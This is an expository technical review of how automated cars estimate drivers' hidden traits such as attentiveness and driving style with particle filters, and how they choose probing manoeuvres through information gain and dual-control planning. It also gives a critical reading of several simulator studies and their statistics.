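A single switching probability works badly when one part of the hidden state changes quickly and another slowly. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) uses two levels to model drivers who meet the same automated car repeatedly. The fast level is the driver's current strategy, a set of reward weights that trade progress against safety. The slow level is the driver's impression of the automated car, on a scale from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive). This impression affects the strategy, because a driver who expects the car to give way puts more weight on progress.

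The car tracks both levels with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses. It keeps 20 guesses about the impression and, for each, 50 guesses about the strategy. At each one-second step, the impression drifts slightly, with a 2 per cent chance of jumping to a random value. The strategy moves halfway towards the value that the impression implies, with some added noise.

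To score the strategies, the filter uses the driver's last five actions, giving each one 0.7 times the weight of the one after it. It then blends the new scores with the old ones in a ratio of four to one, so that one odd action cannot eliminate most of the guesses. The impression is harder to infer because it affects the driver's actions only through the strategy, so the filter also uses what the driver has seen the automated car do, such as how closely it cut in. It uses this evidence only when the automated car is ahead and within 25 metres, since ordinary driving further away would distort the estimate.

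In simulation, the estimated impression was typically off by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test was fairly easy for the filter, because the simulated drivers formed their impressions with the same formula that the filter uses as evidence. The drivers' strategies were harder to track, because they sometimes changed abruptly according to rules that the filter did not contain.

Mun and colleagues do not model attention, but the same structure would suit phone use. Whether the driver is writing a message could be the slow state, and where the driver is looking could be the fast one. A glance at the road would then raise the predicted probability of braking for the next moment, without leading the car to infer that the driver had put the phone away.

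Splitting a belief into two levels does not by itself make it adaptable. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* uses one belief over intentions and another over the ways of carrying out each intention, and says this arrangement smooths the estimate over time. But its update gives the same answer as a single belief over every combination of the two. It also doesn't model switching, so old evidence counts as much as new.

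### Recognising a bad estimate

If the belief never moves, the driver may have had nothing to react to. The types may also be too similar, or s may be so large that the effect of each observation fades before the next one arrives. A modeller can check by calculating how far each possible response would shift the belief. A prior of exactly 0 also keeps the belief from moving, because multiplying 0 by any evidence still gives 0. Random jumps like those in BAIT prevent a possibility from being ruled out permanently.

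If the belief about the driver's type flips with each action, the model probably assumes too little noise or scores too short a stretch of behaviour. Smoothing helps, but it delays the response to a real change. Some flips are correct, since a driver who is texting does look up and down.

A confident but wrong belief is the most dangerous kind because it looks just like a correct one. The model can form such a belief about the aggressive, attentive driver from the earlier example if it has no type for them. After five braking responses and five failures to brake when the automated car edges in, the probability of "distracted" is above 0.999. Estimating β would not reveal the error, because the distracted type predicts this driver's responses perfectly until the cars get closer.

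A modeller can detect overconfidence by comparing many predictions with what happened. When a model gives a lane change a probability of 0.9, the driver should change lanes about 90 per cent of the time. In Kılınç and colleagues' better model, the average gap between the predicted and actual frequencies was 5.6 percentage points, and drivers changed lanes much more often than predicted when the model gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Adjusting the probabilities to match the frequencies in separate data reduced the average gap to 2.2 points. Checking estimates of attention this way would require a record of where each driver was looking.

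## Choosing actions that reveal the driver's type

An automated car learns a driver's type much faster by edging in than by holding back, so it can choose some actions in order to learn from the driver's reaction. Sadigh and colleagues built their 2016 planner around such actions, called probes. To choose a probe, the car has to estimate beforehand how much it would learn from an action.

### Measuring what a probe would reveal

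Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

The sum runs over the types. With two types, the entropy is 1 bit when each has a probability of 0.5, and 0 when the car is certain. The information gain of an action is the expected fall in entropy after the car has seen the driver's reaction:

information gain = H(b) − E[H(b')]

Here b' is the belief after the reaction, and E is the average over the possible reactions, weighted by their probabilities.

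In the running example, suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type and edges in. The driver brakes with probability 0.73, which raises the probability of "attentive" to 0.66 and leaves an entropy of 0.93 bits. The driver keeps speed with probability 0.27, which lowers the probability of "attentive" to 0.09 and leaves 0.43 bits. The information gain is therefore

1 − (0.73 × 0.93 + 0.27 × 0.43) ≈ 0.21 bits

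The same calculation for holding back gives about 0.0035 bits, some sixty times less.

Edging in is risky. Under this prior, half of all drivers are distracted and half of those do not brake, so in a quarter of probes the car moves towards a distracted driver who keeps coming. These dangerous cases are also the most informative, because about three quarters of the expected information gain comes from the occasions when the driver fails to brake, and nearly all of those drivers are distracted.

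With a more realistic prior, edging in is less dangerous but also less informative. If only 4.5 per cent of drivers are distracted, as in the roadside count of phone use, the entropy starts at 0.26 bits and edging in reduces it by about 0.05 bits on average. About 2 per cent of probes then involve a distracted driver who fails to brake, instead of 25 per cent. Although the average entropy over all reactions has to fall, a single reaction can leave the car less certain than before. For example, one failure to brake lowers the probability of "attentive" from 0.955 to 0.67, which raises the entropy from 0.26 to 0.92 bits.

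### The planning algorithm

A real car chooses among continuous steering and acceleration commands, so it can't simply list its options and compare their information gains. Sadigh and colleagues have it repeat these steps throughout the encounter:

1. Propose a plan, u_R, for the next few time steps.
2. For each type θ, compute the driver's best response to that plan.
3. Predict what the car would believe after seeing each response.
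4. Score the plan by the expected fall in entropy, plus a reward for driving well.
5. Adjust the plan in the direction that raises the score, and return to the second step until the score stops improving.
6. Carry out the first action in the plan, observe what the driver really does, update the belief and start again.

The method plans only a short stretch of driving at a time, and it replans often enough to respond to whatever the driver does next. It does not compute a complete strategy in advance for every possible reaction.

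The planner overestimates how much information the car will gain about the driver, because it leaves out the noise in drivers' choices. For a probe with a risk just below 1, an attentive driver's best action is to brake and a distracted driver's is to keep speed. The planner therefore predicts that every attentive driver will brake and no distracted driver will, which gives a gain of about 0.32 bits. The true gain is about 0.21 bits, because nearly half of the distracted drivers brake anyway.

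To improve the plan, the researchers used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the score from successive gradients. It finds the best plan near its starting point, which may not be the best plan overall. They described the whole procedure as "close to real-time" and said it still needed to be faster.

### How the driver's response changes with the plan

To adjust its plan, the car needs to know how a small change in its own action would change the score. Part of the effect is direct, and part comes through the driver's response:

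dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

Here u_H* is the driver's best response to u_R. The car computes this gradient for each type and averages the results using its belief.

The term ∂u_H*/∂u_R is difficult to compute because u_H* is the result of an optimisation and has no formula that the car can differentiate. The car could change each steering and acceleration command slightly and solve the driver's problem again each time. For a plan of five steps with two commands per step, this would require ten extra optimisations per driver type for every adjustment to the plan.

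Implicit differentiation avoids this. At the driver's best response, a small change in the driver's action neither raises nor lowers the reward, so

∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(u_R)

This has to remain true as u_R changes. Differentiating both sides with respect to u_R gives

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and therefore

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The 2016 paper prints the two factors in the opposite order. The order doesn't matter when each factor is a single number, but it does when they are matrices, as they are for a plan with several steps. Sadigh's thesis has the right order. *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (2016) derives the same result for optimisation problems in general.

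The inverse exists when the driver's reward curves downwards in every direction at its peak. If the reward has a flat ridge, a range of actions is equally good, so the driver has no single best response and the formula fails. The formula also assumes that the driver can adjust every action slightly in either direction. A driver who is already braking as hard as possible cannot brake harder, however far the car moves in. A gradient also cannot predict a jump, such as when a driver gives up on passing ahead of the car and drops in behind it.

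A simple reward shows what the formula measures:

R_H = −(u_H − 1)² − k(u_H + u_R − 1)²

Think of u_H as how far the driver moves forward and u_R as how far the automated car moves into the same space. The first term says that the driver would like to advance by 1. The second penalises the driver when the two movements together depart from 1, and k says how much this matters. Differentiating with respect to u_H and setting the result to zero gives

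u_H* = 1 − [k / (1 + k)] · u_R

The slope is −k/(1 + k). The general formula agrees, since the second derivative is −2(1 + k) and the mixed derivative is −2k.

The slope is −0.8 for an attentive driver (k = 4) and −0.2 for a distracted one (k = 0.25). If the automated car moves in by 0.5, the attentive driver gives up 0.4 and the distracted driver 0.1. The difference between their responses is 0.6 × u_R, so it grows as the car moves further in, and the planner can follow the gradient towards a plan that distinguishes the two types of driver.

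If the robot does nothing in this example (u_R = 0), both drivers advance by exactly 1. A tiny movement in either direction separates them by the same amount, so the gradient of the information gain is zero at u_R = 0. A gradient search that started there and maximized only information gain would stay there, even though a larger movement would reveal a great deal about the driver's type.

### The probes that emerge

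Sadigh and colleagues gave the car the driver models and the information gain but did not program any particular probe. The optimisation produced a different manoeuvre in each of three simulated situations.

When the other driver was in the next lane of a motorway, the car edged into that lane. When the other driver was behind it in the same lane, it braked slightly. At an intersection, it inched forward. In each case, a comparison car used the same driver models and belief updates but received no reward for gaining information. That car stayed in its lane, drove straight on or waited at the intersection, so attentive and distracted drivers had little reason to behave differently.

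The car also changed its probes as it learned about the driver. If the driver turned out to be distracted, the car returned to its lane, braked less or backed out of the intersection. It did this because, even while probing, the planner included the ordinary driving reward in its score, and that reward penalises closeness to other cars.

Sadigh's thesis adds a case in which the hidden trait is an intention, namely whether the driver alongside wants to merge into the automated car's lane. A passive car detects small changes in the other car's speed and position that could mean several things. The active car slows down and shifts away to make room, which gives a driver who wants to merge a reason to start moving across and so reveal the intention. In the simulation, the driver completed the merge sooner than with the passive car, even though the automated car had no reward for helping.

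This last probe is much more attractive than the others because it opens a gap instead of closing one. If the car has misjudged the driver, it loses only a little time. Entropy alone gives no reason to prefer such a probe, so the preference has to come from the other terms in the planner's reward.

### Choosing a weight for information

The full score adds the two parts together:

r = r_R + λ · [H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1})]

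Here r_R is the car's reward for its task, which includes avoiding collisions, and λ is the amount of task reward the car would give up for one bit of information. The thesis multiplies the information term by λ, so a larger λ means more probing. The 2016 paper multiplies the task reward by λ instead, which has the opposite effect. The researchers chose the value of λ by experiment in both versions.

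Suppose edging in earns the car 1 unit less task reward than holding back. At a prior of 0.5, edging in yields about 0.205 bits more information, so the car will probe if λ is above 4.9. At the 4.5 per cent base rate, the extra gain is about 0.049 bits, so λ has to be above 20. A λ between these values therefore makes the car probe when it is very unsure about the driver and hold back when it is fairly confident.

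Information gain cannot exceed the current entropy, so a car that maximises the combined score gives up at most λ · H(b) of expected task reward compared with its best plan without the information term. With two types this limit is at most λ, and it falls to zero as the car becomes certain. Wang and colleagues proved a similar bound for their planner from November 2026, which measures the driver's trait on a continuous scale. They replace entropy with clarity, defined as 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate), and penalise the car for low clarity. The penalty is half of its maximum when the variance is 1 and about a tenth when the variance is 0.1.

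Wang and colleagues present this fading as an advantage over earlier planners that either need a rule for when to stop probing or probe for too long, but the entropy term also fades. The harder problem is that neither term depends on whether the car has any use for the information. A car that plans to stay in its lane for the next ten miles gets the same credit for discovering that a neighbouring driver is distracted as one that needs to merge now.

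Information about the driver's type can also be a poor guide to what would help, as the earlier comparison between a driver with a small collision weight and one who fails to notice the car 66 per cent of the time shows. The table gives the information gain from each action, in bits, at a prior of 0.5 under each model of the distracted type.

| Automated car | Distracted driver has a small collision weight | Distracted driver misses the car 66% of the time |
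|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Edges in | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Edges in twice as far | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Edges in and sounds its horn | 0.21 | 0 |

Under the first model, a bolder probe reveals less, because even a distracted driver usually brakes for it. Under the second, it reveals more, so a planner that maximises information would move the car further into the path of a driver who has not seen it. If the horn makes every driver notice the car, attentive and distracted drivers respond identically, so using it reveals nothing about their type. However, 95 per cent of them brake. A planner that maximised only information would never use the horn, even though the horn makes it unnecessary to know the driver's type.

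Explicit rewards for information remain in use despite this. For example, *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* chooses its probes by minimising the expected future entropy of a belief over aggressive, neutral and cooperative drivers. The approach is easy to add to an existing planner and works well enough if someone tunes λ for the situations the car will meet.

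### What information is worth to the task

The alternative is to value information only for the better decisions it allows. In the milder merging example from earlier, a collision is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for another gap, and one in 20 merges in front of a distracted driver ends in a crash. If p is the probability that the driver is distracted, the expected harm from merging is 50p times the harm from waiting. At the base rate of 0.045, merging is 2.25 times as bad as waiting, so the car waits for another gap.

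Suppose the car edges in once before deciding whether to merge. If the driver brakes, p falls to 0.024 and merging is still 1.2 times as bad as waiting. If the driver keeps speed, p rises to 0.33 and merging is nearly 17 times as bad. The car will wait in either case, so the 0.05 bits of information it gains by edging in have no value.

Two probes can make merging better than waiting. If the driver brakes both times, p falls to 0.013 and the expected loss from merging is only 0.64 waits. This happens with probability 0.88, so a plan to probe up to twice, stopping if the driver fails to brake, saves an average of 0.32 waits. The plan is worthwhile if the total expected loss from the probes themselves is smaller than that, but it could easily be larger. In about 3.4 per cent of these plans, the driver will be distracted and fail to brake at some point. If more than about one in 107 of those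 failures led to a crash, the expected damage would exceed the saving. The probes would therefore have to be at least five times safer than an actual merge in front of a distracted driver.

A planner has to look two reactions ahead to find the benefit of probing. If it looks only one reaction ahead, it correctly calculates that a single probe has no benefit, so it never starts probing.

Solving the full POMDP does this kind of calculation for every possible sequence of actions and reactions. The best achievable value from a state x and a belief b satisfies

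V(x, b) = max over u_R of { r_R + E[V(x', b')] }

where x' and b' are the next state and belief. There is no reward for information in the equation. But V depends on the belief, so an action that leads to a more useful belief scores higher, and the car probes exactly as much as the task justifies. Control engineers call this dual control, after work by Feldbaum in 1960, because each action both moves the system and reveals something about it. Adding a separate reward for information, as Sadigh and colleagues do, is explicit dual control. In implicit dual control, the planner approximates the equation above and probing arises from it.

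Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Sadigh and colleagues mention one by Nikolaidis and colleagues with discrete states and actions. Even with two types of driver, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and a planner must compute the value of every combination of belief and physical state. Dividing the belief into steps helps, but the computation grows exponentially.

Approximate POMDP planning can still be useful. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (2017) applied it to freeway driving with a very simple model of other drivers. It found that estimating the drivers' internal states improved the planner's performance, and that accounting for uncertainty about those states could improve it further.

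### A bonus that approximates the best plan

Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, took a middle course with a planner called intention POMDP-lite. It assumes that a driver is either aggressive or conservative and stays that way during the encounter. While planning, it keeps the belief fixed, which turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process and makes it much easier to solve. To compensate, it adds a bonus for actions that are likely to change the belief:

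bonus = β_x · E[Σ |b'(θ) − b(θ)|]

β_x is a constant (unrelated to the β for noisy choices). This is still an explicit reward for information, but it comes with a proof. If the constant is large enough, the car's decisions are close to the best possible ones in all but a limited number of time steps. The constant that the proof requires grows with the square of the number of states, however, and in practice the researchers tried a range of values and kept the one that performed best. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance about the planner they tested.

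The bonus also favours the more informative action less strongly than information gain does. In the running example, the expected change in the belief is 0.45 for edging in and 0.065 for holding back, a ratio of seven, compared with sixty for information gain. The ratio is smaller because the change in belief is roughly proportional to the difference between the two types' reactions, whereas information gain is roughly proportional to the square of that difference. A car with this bonus therefore has relatively more reason to try gentle probes.

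To learn how drivers react, the researchers recorded ten people in a driving simulator. Each person drove eight times aggressively and eight times conservatively while an experimenter drove the "robot" car. The model predicted drivers' accelerations poorly when it ignored what had just happened between the two cars. Two steps of history were enough, and more added little.

The car also used the experimenter's own driving to estimate how likely a careful expert would be to take a given action in a given situation. It multiplied its bonus for probing by that probability, so the bonus was small where the expert had never probed. In 200 simulated runs per situation, this car reached its goal faster than one with no bonus when there was room to probe safely. When the cars started close together at high speed, the expert's example made it hold back from probing, and it had far fewer near-misses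 than a car with an unrestricted bonus.

Chen and colleagues gave the planner 0.33 seconds to choose each action, and simplifying the world helped it meet that limit. The cars followed fixed paths, the robot could only accelerate, hold its speed, slow down or switch lanes, and the driver model divided distances into "near", "middle" and "far". Choosing how many centimetres to edge into a lane would require a more detailed model.

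### Planning over a tree of reactions

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) drops the bonus and approximates the dual control equation directly. Its planner builds a scenario tree that starts from the current situation and has a branch for each of several possible reactions by the driver. At the end of each branch, the planner calculates the new positions and the new belief, then branches again. The car can choose a different action on each branch, so the tree accounts for the car knowing more later.

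The number of branches grows exponentially, so the planner stops branching after a few steps. In one illustration, the tree branches for two steps and then follows each resulting path for four more without learning anything further. The branch probabilities must depend on the car's own actions. If the planner fixed them in advance, it could plan for different kinds of driver but would assign no value to finding out which kind it faced.

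In the first test, the other driver's behaviour was a mixture of what a focused driver and a distracted driver would do. Both the mixture and the driver's preferred lane were hidden. The implicit planner approached along the middle of the road, which left the car room to escape to either side and prompted a reaction that revealed the driver's preference.

Hu and Fisac compared this implicit planner with an explicit one that used an information term and a carefully tuned λ, running 100 simulations at each of a range of settings. Both dual planners had fewer collisions than the alternatives, but the explicit one consistently drove less efficiently. In one run, the driver was willing to make room. The implicit planner detected this and overtook in 6 seconds, while a planner that learned only passively was still behind when the simulation ended at 10 seconds.

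Hu and Fisac report that the implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15 per cent even at its least cautious setting, a bound far too loose for real traffic. The results therefore indicate which planner uses its information better, but not how safe either would be on a road. The simulated drivers also followed the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them.

With one other person, the implicit planner took an average of 0.478 seconds per decision, about the same as the explicit planner's 0.481. A version with the same kind of tree but no learning took 0.184 seconds. With three other people, the implicit planner took 4.03 seconds. The simulation required a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so the implicit planner took more than twice the available time with one person and about 20 times the available time with three.

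### Does implicit planning work better?

Later comparisons mostly favour implicit planning, although each result depends on how the researchers reimplemented the competing methods. Qi and colleagues tested five planners in 600 simulated merges each, half with cautious drivers and half with aggressive ones. No planner had a collision. The table shows how often each planner merged in front of the other driver, its accumulated driving cost, and its average computation time per decision.

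| Planner | Merged in front | Driving cost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares for the worst case | 1.0% | 579 | 0.05 |
| Several futures, no reactions | 4.6% | 315 | 0.32 |
| Several futures with reactions | 24.6% | 110 | 0.43 |
| Explicit dual control | 47.3% | 81 | 0.43 |
| Implicit dual control | 43.0% | 69 | 1.15 |

Two changes other than probing produced most of the improvement in driving cost. Planning for several futures reduced it from 579 to 315, and representing other drivers' reactions reduced it further to 110. Adding probing then nearly doubled the number of merges in front. If the cars merged only in front of cautious drivers, they could do so at most 50 per cent of the time, so both dual planners found most of the available opportunities.

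The explicit planner merged in front slightly more often but drove less smoothly, with nearly twice the control effort, which Qi and colleagues attribute to unnecessary probing. Their planner is a crude example of the explicit approach, though, because it doesn't calculate information gain. It rewards the car for getting close to the other driver while that driver's type is uncertain. This also explains why it is so much faster than the implicit planner. In Hu and Fisac's test, the two kinds of planner took equally long because both updated the belief along every branch.

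Wang and colleagues ran 500 simulated merges per method. Their version of the Berkeley algorithm succeeded in 86.6 per cent, their version of Hu and Fisac's in 91.4 per cent, and their own planner, which has an explicit penalty for uncertainty, in 94.6 per cent. The comparison puts the Berkeley algorithm at a disadvantage, because the rebuilt version used less than a seventh of the control effort of any other method and so probably probed very gently. It also shows that an explicit penalty can beat an implicit method, at least when the car's safety margins also adapt to its uncertainty.

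Their timings do not favour one approach either. In merging, the Berkeley algorithm took 1.24 seconds per decision, Hu and Fisac's method took 0.82 and their own took 0.32. At intersections, Hu and Fisac's method was the slowest, at 2.12 seconds. Only D-MPPI, a sampling-based method from 2024 that also accounts for what the car will learn, was fast enough in merging, where a new decision was due every 0.1 seconds. It took 0.08 seconds and succeeded in 92.6 per cent of merges, but it took 0.26 seconds at intersections.

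### Making the computation affordable

The tree grows faster with more traffic. With five other drivers, each of whom may yield or not, there are 32 combinations of reactions at the first step and 1,024 after two. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* plans for up to five nearby drivers on a three-lane road, but samples only two combinations at each branch point, so its tree follows four possible futures. Even so, the planner has to solve for 819 integer variables, which represent choices such as which lane to be in and which side of each car to pass, and this takes between 0.4 and 3 seconds.

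The researchers trained a neural network to predict these choices from problems that the full planner had already solved. The planner accepted a prediction when the network was at least 95 per cent confident and worked out the rest. The network's predictions decided 76 per cent of the choices, almost always correctly, and made the planner 2.5 times faster on average. In one example, the planner had to work out only whether to change lanes, which depended on whether the driver in the other lane would yield. The car edged towards that lane, the driver sped up, and the car waited for the driver to pass before moving over. Each decision still took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, but the car needed one every 0.2 seconds.

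Qi and colleagues reduced computation in another way, by using the most computationally demanding planner only when it was likely to matter. They trained a small neural network to choose among three planners, given both cars' positions and speeds and the current belief. Its task was to pick the simplest planner that would perform nearly as well as the best one. During training, they penalised it more heavily for choosing a planner that was too simple than for one that was too elaborate.

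The resulting system used implicit dual control in only 1.4 per cent of time steps, the planner that models reactions without probing in 42.3 per cent, and the worst-case planner in 56.3 per cent. It merged in front 44.8 per cent of the time, about as often as full implicit dual control, and its driving cost was 72, compared with 69 for full implicit dual control. In one merge, it switched to dual control and accelerated briefly to test whether the other driver would yield, then returned to a simpler planner once the driver had done so.

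Switching reduced the average computation time from 1.15 seconds to 0.31, but the average is the wrong measure for a car that has to act on time. The system is still slow in the few moments when it needs to probe. A decision then takes about 1.15 seconds, while the simulation requires one every 0.05 seconds. The other driver's attention could change before the car has worked out how to test it.

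## Testing the model with real people

Simulated drivers follow the same model that the car uses to predict them, so a test of the model needs real people. The Berkeley researchers ran two small studies in a driving simulator. The first, described in Sadigh's thesis, used a reward function fitted beforehand and tested whether an automated car could influence ten licensed drivers as planned. The drivers slowed down when the car merged in front of them. When it blocked two lanes, they steered round it on the intended side, and at an intersection it got more of them to cross first. Their reactions went in the predicted direction but did not match the model exactly. The second study added attentiveness as the hidden trait.

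### Eight drivers and a phone game

Sadigh and colleagues recruited six men and two women aged 21 to 26, all with a licence and at least two years' driving experience. The participants drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, in the same three situations as the simulated drivers.

For the attentive condition, the researchers asked people to watch the road and avoid collisions. For the distracted condition, they asked the same people to play a game on a mobile phone while driving. In both conditions, each person met an active car, which planned probes to gain information, and a passive car, which only observed. The researchers varied the order of the four resulting conditions between people.

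In each encounter, the study measured the probability that the car assigned to the driver being attentive. Across both cars, this probability averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The gap was significantly wider with the active car, which assigned a higher probability to attentive drivers and a lower one to distracted drivers than the passive car did.

The drivers' reactions explain the difference. Attentive drivers kept further than distracted drivers from a car that nudged in or braked ahead of them, and they tended to slow down when it inched into the intersection. With the passive car, the two groups drove much more alike.

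As in the simulations, the active car backed off when the driver was distracted. Its estimates were therefore good enough for it to adjust its driving sensibly, which is encouraging given that the researchers had set the model's distracted type by hand.

### How much eight drivers can show

The statistics look far too strong for a study of eight people. An F value compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation in the data. Sadigh and colleagues report F = 3080 for the difference between attentive and distracted drivers, and F = 1445 for the interaction, which tests whether the active car distinguished the two better. They do not report the degrees of freedom, which would show how many independent measurements the analysis assumed.

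If each driver counted once, an F of 3080 would require the gap of 0.32 between the two averages to be almost identical for everyone. Its standard deviation across the eight drivers would be only 0.016, so most of their individual gaps would lie between 0.30 and 0.34, and people don't drive that uniformly. The analysis included time as a covariate, so it very probably treated every time step as a separate measurement. The study of ten drivers also suggests this, because one comparison of two conditions has 160 degrees of freedom for error, while ten people would normally provide nine.

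The car's belief at one moment is nearly the same as its belief a fraction of a second earlier, so successive time steps add little evidence. If each drive contributed 100 time steps whose errors had a correlation of 0.9, the F values should be about 90 times smaller, or roughly 34 and 16. Both would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for eight people, which is about 5.6. The direction of the result is probably right, but the published p-values are a poor measure of how sure we should be. A count of how many drivers the active car judged more accurately would have been more useful. If it had done so for all eight, the probability of all eight going the same way by chance would be 1 in 128.

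The comparison also doesn't show that the car needed to plan its probes, because the passive car did not probe at all. A car that made the same small nudge every time might have learned as much as one that calculated its information gain.

Averages of 0.66 and 0.34 are also modest for a car that has to decide whether to merge. If the car starts from the roadside distraction rate of 0.045, evidence that would raise the probability of "attentive" from 0.5 to 0.66 lowers the probability of distraction only to 0.024. In the milder merging example earlier, the car should wait until that probability is below 0.02. The active car's final estimates were probably better than these averages, because the averages include the passive car and the start of each encounter, when neither car had much evidence.

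A more basic limitation is that drivers were told to play a phone game, which differs from a natural lapse in attention. The game lasted throughout the drive, so the car never had to detect that a driver had just looked away or back. The instructions may also have changed what people were trying to do, because only the attentive condition explicitly asked them to avoid collisions. If distracted drivers responded less to the car, they may not have seen it, or they may have cared more about the game. The study therefore can't show whether inattention should be modelled as part of the reward function.

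The researchers also did not test whether better estimates led to fewer collisions or faster merges. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimation "is not the end goal" and that they did not measure whether people accept being probed. In the thesis, Sadigh adds that in some experiments the car came dangerously close to the other car or even hit it, and attributes this to shortcomings in the car's ordinary driving reward.

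### From better estimates to better results

In the 2018 journal version, Sadigh and colleagues partly connect estimation with driving performance by adding an analysis of how active estimation affects the robot's own reward. They report that it improves efficiency as well as accuracy. This matters because a probe takes time and effort, so a car could gain more information about a driver and still do worse at its task.

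They also examined how the cars' starting positions affect the car's behaviour, and whether it can estimate a driver's intentions in addition to driving style. The planner adapts to the starting positions, which a fixed rule such as "nudge in, then wait" would ignore. However, the thesis uses a simulated driver to demonstrate that the car can estimate intentions, and its study of attentiveness in real people measures only the car's belief. The gain in efficiency probably comes from tests with simulated drivers too.

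Researchers have measured the results of inference directly in other tasks. The online study of 234 people that Dragan describes included a third robot, which inferred the person's next target and changed its plan before they reached it. It outperformed the robot that replanned only after each move. This is good evidence that inferring what a person wants can improve a shared task, but the robot and the person had the same goal, and the robot did not probe the person.

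Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, studied a situation closer to the motorway example. Twenty-one people drove on a simulated two-lane highway where they and an automated car had to move into each other's lanes. The researchers tested six settings for how much weight the car gave to the driver's reward and measured how long the merges took. A study of attentiveness could also measure merging time.

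### Estimating personality in a crowd

Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) later applied active estimation to personality in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*. Their simulated robot moves through a crowd while estimating the personality of everyone it can see. Three numbers represent each personality, taken from a theory by the psychologist Hans Eysenck: psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism. A neural network, rather than a reward function, predicts how a person with given values would move. The robot otherwise works much like the Berkeley car, but it keeps a separate belief about each person and chooses paths that should reduce its total uncertainty.

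In simulated crowds of one to 100 people, the active robot's average error was 29.2 per cent lower than that of the same robot without the information term. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, was 79.9 per cent lower. The error fell by about half with one person but by only 6 to 13 per cent with 100, because people in a dense crowd already reveal a lot by reacting to each other.

In one test with a single person, the active robot ended up almost certain of its answer, with an entropy of 0.05 compared with 4.08 for the passive robot. But its mean squared error only fell from 3.46 to 1.67, so it may have been overconfident. Some error was unavoidable, since the robot had to choose from a fixed list of personalities and the true one could lie between them. The active robot also had 2,029 close interactions, while the passive robot had 82. As with the Berkeley car, a simpler robot that just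 approached people might have obtained much of the benefit.

Ji and colleagues then tested the robot with 20 adults aged 22 to 31. Each person filled in a 48-question personality test, then used arrow keys to steer a dot through a simulated crowd for 160 seconds. One of the other dots was the robot, but the researchers did not tell participants that it might be there. This was sensible, because people may behave differently when they know a robot is studying them.

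The robot's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the questionnaire scores. When the researchers sorted people into "active/aggressive" and "shy/tense", the robot was right for 14 of the 20 people (70 per cent). Always guessing the larger group would have been right for 11. A method with a true accuracy of 55 per cent would get at least 14 right in about one study in eight, so this is weak evidence that the robot does better than guessing.

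The reported p-value for the correlation, below 0.001, also seems to be based on several pairs of scores per person. With 20 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.47 would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. The published value fits 60 pairs, three for each person. Combining the three traits can also produce a correlation even if the robot's estimates don't distinguish between people, for example if everybody scores higher on extraversion than on psychoticism and the estimates follow the same pattern.

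This study had no passive robot for comparison, so it doesn't show that probing improved the estimates of real people's traits. When asked about comfort, 16 of the 20 participants (80 per cent) reported no unacceptable behaviour by any of the other dots. Before the study, the researchers had reduced the robot's tendency to interact. Participants did not know which dot was the robot, so their answers, whether favourable or not, were not necessarily about its probes.

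The same 20 people also watched videos of simulated crowds and labelled the personality of highlighted dots. They were right 81.5 per cent of the time when the crowd contained the active robot and 63.9 per cent when it contained the passive one. With only five dots in the crowd, the figures were 78.8 and 40.9 per cent. The viewers did not use the robot's calculations, so this supports the idea that probing produces revealing reactions. But the reactions came from simulated people whose behaviour followed their assigned personalities.

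Ji and colleagues compared seven autistic participants, aged 9 to 20, with eight neurotypical participants, aged 10 to 16. Each played a version of the game six times over three days. The robot's estimates for the autistic group were more extreme, more certain and more consistent between sessions. The researchers attribute this to restricted and repetitive behaviour, such as heading for every target regardless of collisions. They suggest that the method could eventually help with diagnosis.

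The groups differed in too many other ways for the comparison to support that explanation. The neurotypical participants averaged 118 on an intelligence test, compared with about 73 for the six autistic participants with scores. The neurotypical participant with the lowest score, 85, also had extreme estimates, which Ji and colleagues recognise as a sign that intelligence may matter. Six of the seven autistic participants were male, while six of the eight neurotypical participants were female. The autistic participants had also practised for at least half an hour and the neurotypical participants for no more than five minutes, and this difference alone could have made the autistic participants' play more consistent.

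### Drivers facing different automated cars

Probing relies on drivers reacting to the automated car. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, examined these reactions without assuming that drivers maximise a reward. They used data from 50 people who drove in a virtual-reality simulator and met three kinds of automated car at a four-way intersection with yield signs. One always yielded, one never did, and the third decided with a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

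A response map predicts the driver's acceleration or braking from the positions of both cars over the previous three seconds, after allowing half a second for the driver to react. Broaddus and colleagues used a linear formula, which is easy to inspect. They fitted it separately for each type of car, each traffic situation and each order of crossing. Of the 42 resulting groups, 31 had enough data.

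The maps showed the expected pattern of slowing, waiting and accelerating in 19 of the 31 groups. They also differed between types of automated car. In one situation where the automated car crossed first, drivers braked for the yielding car and the one that imitated people, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded because it cleared the intersection quickly. The automated car's behaviour therefore affected the driver's in this simulator, as probing assumes.

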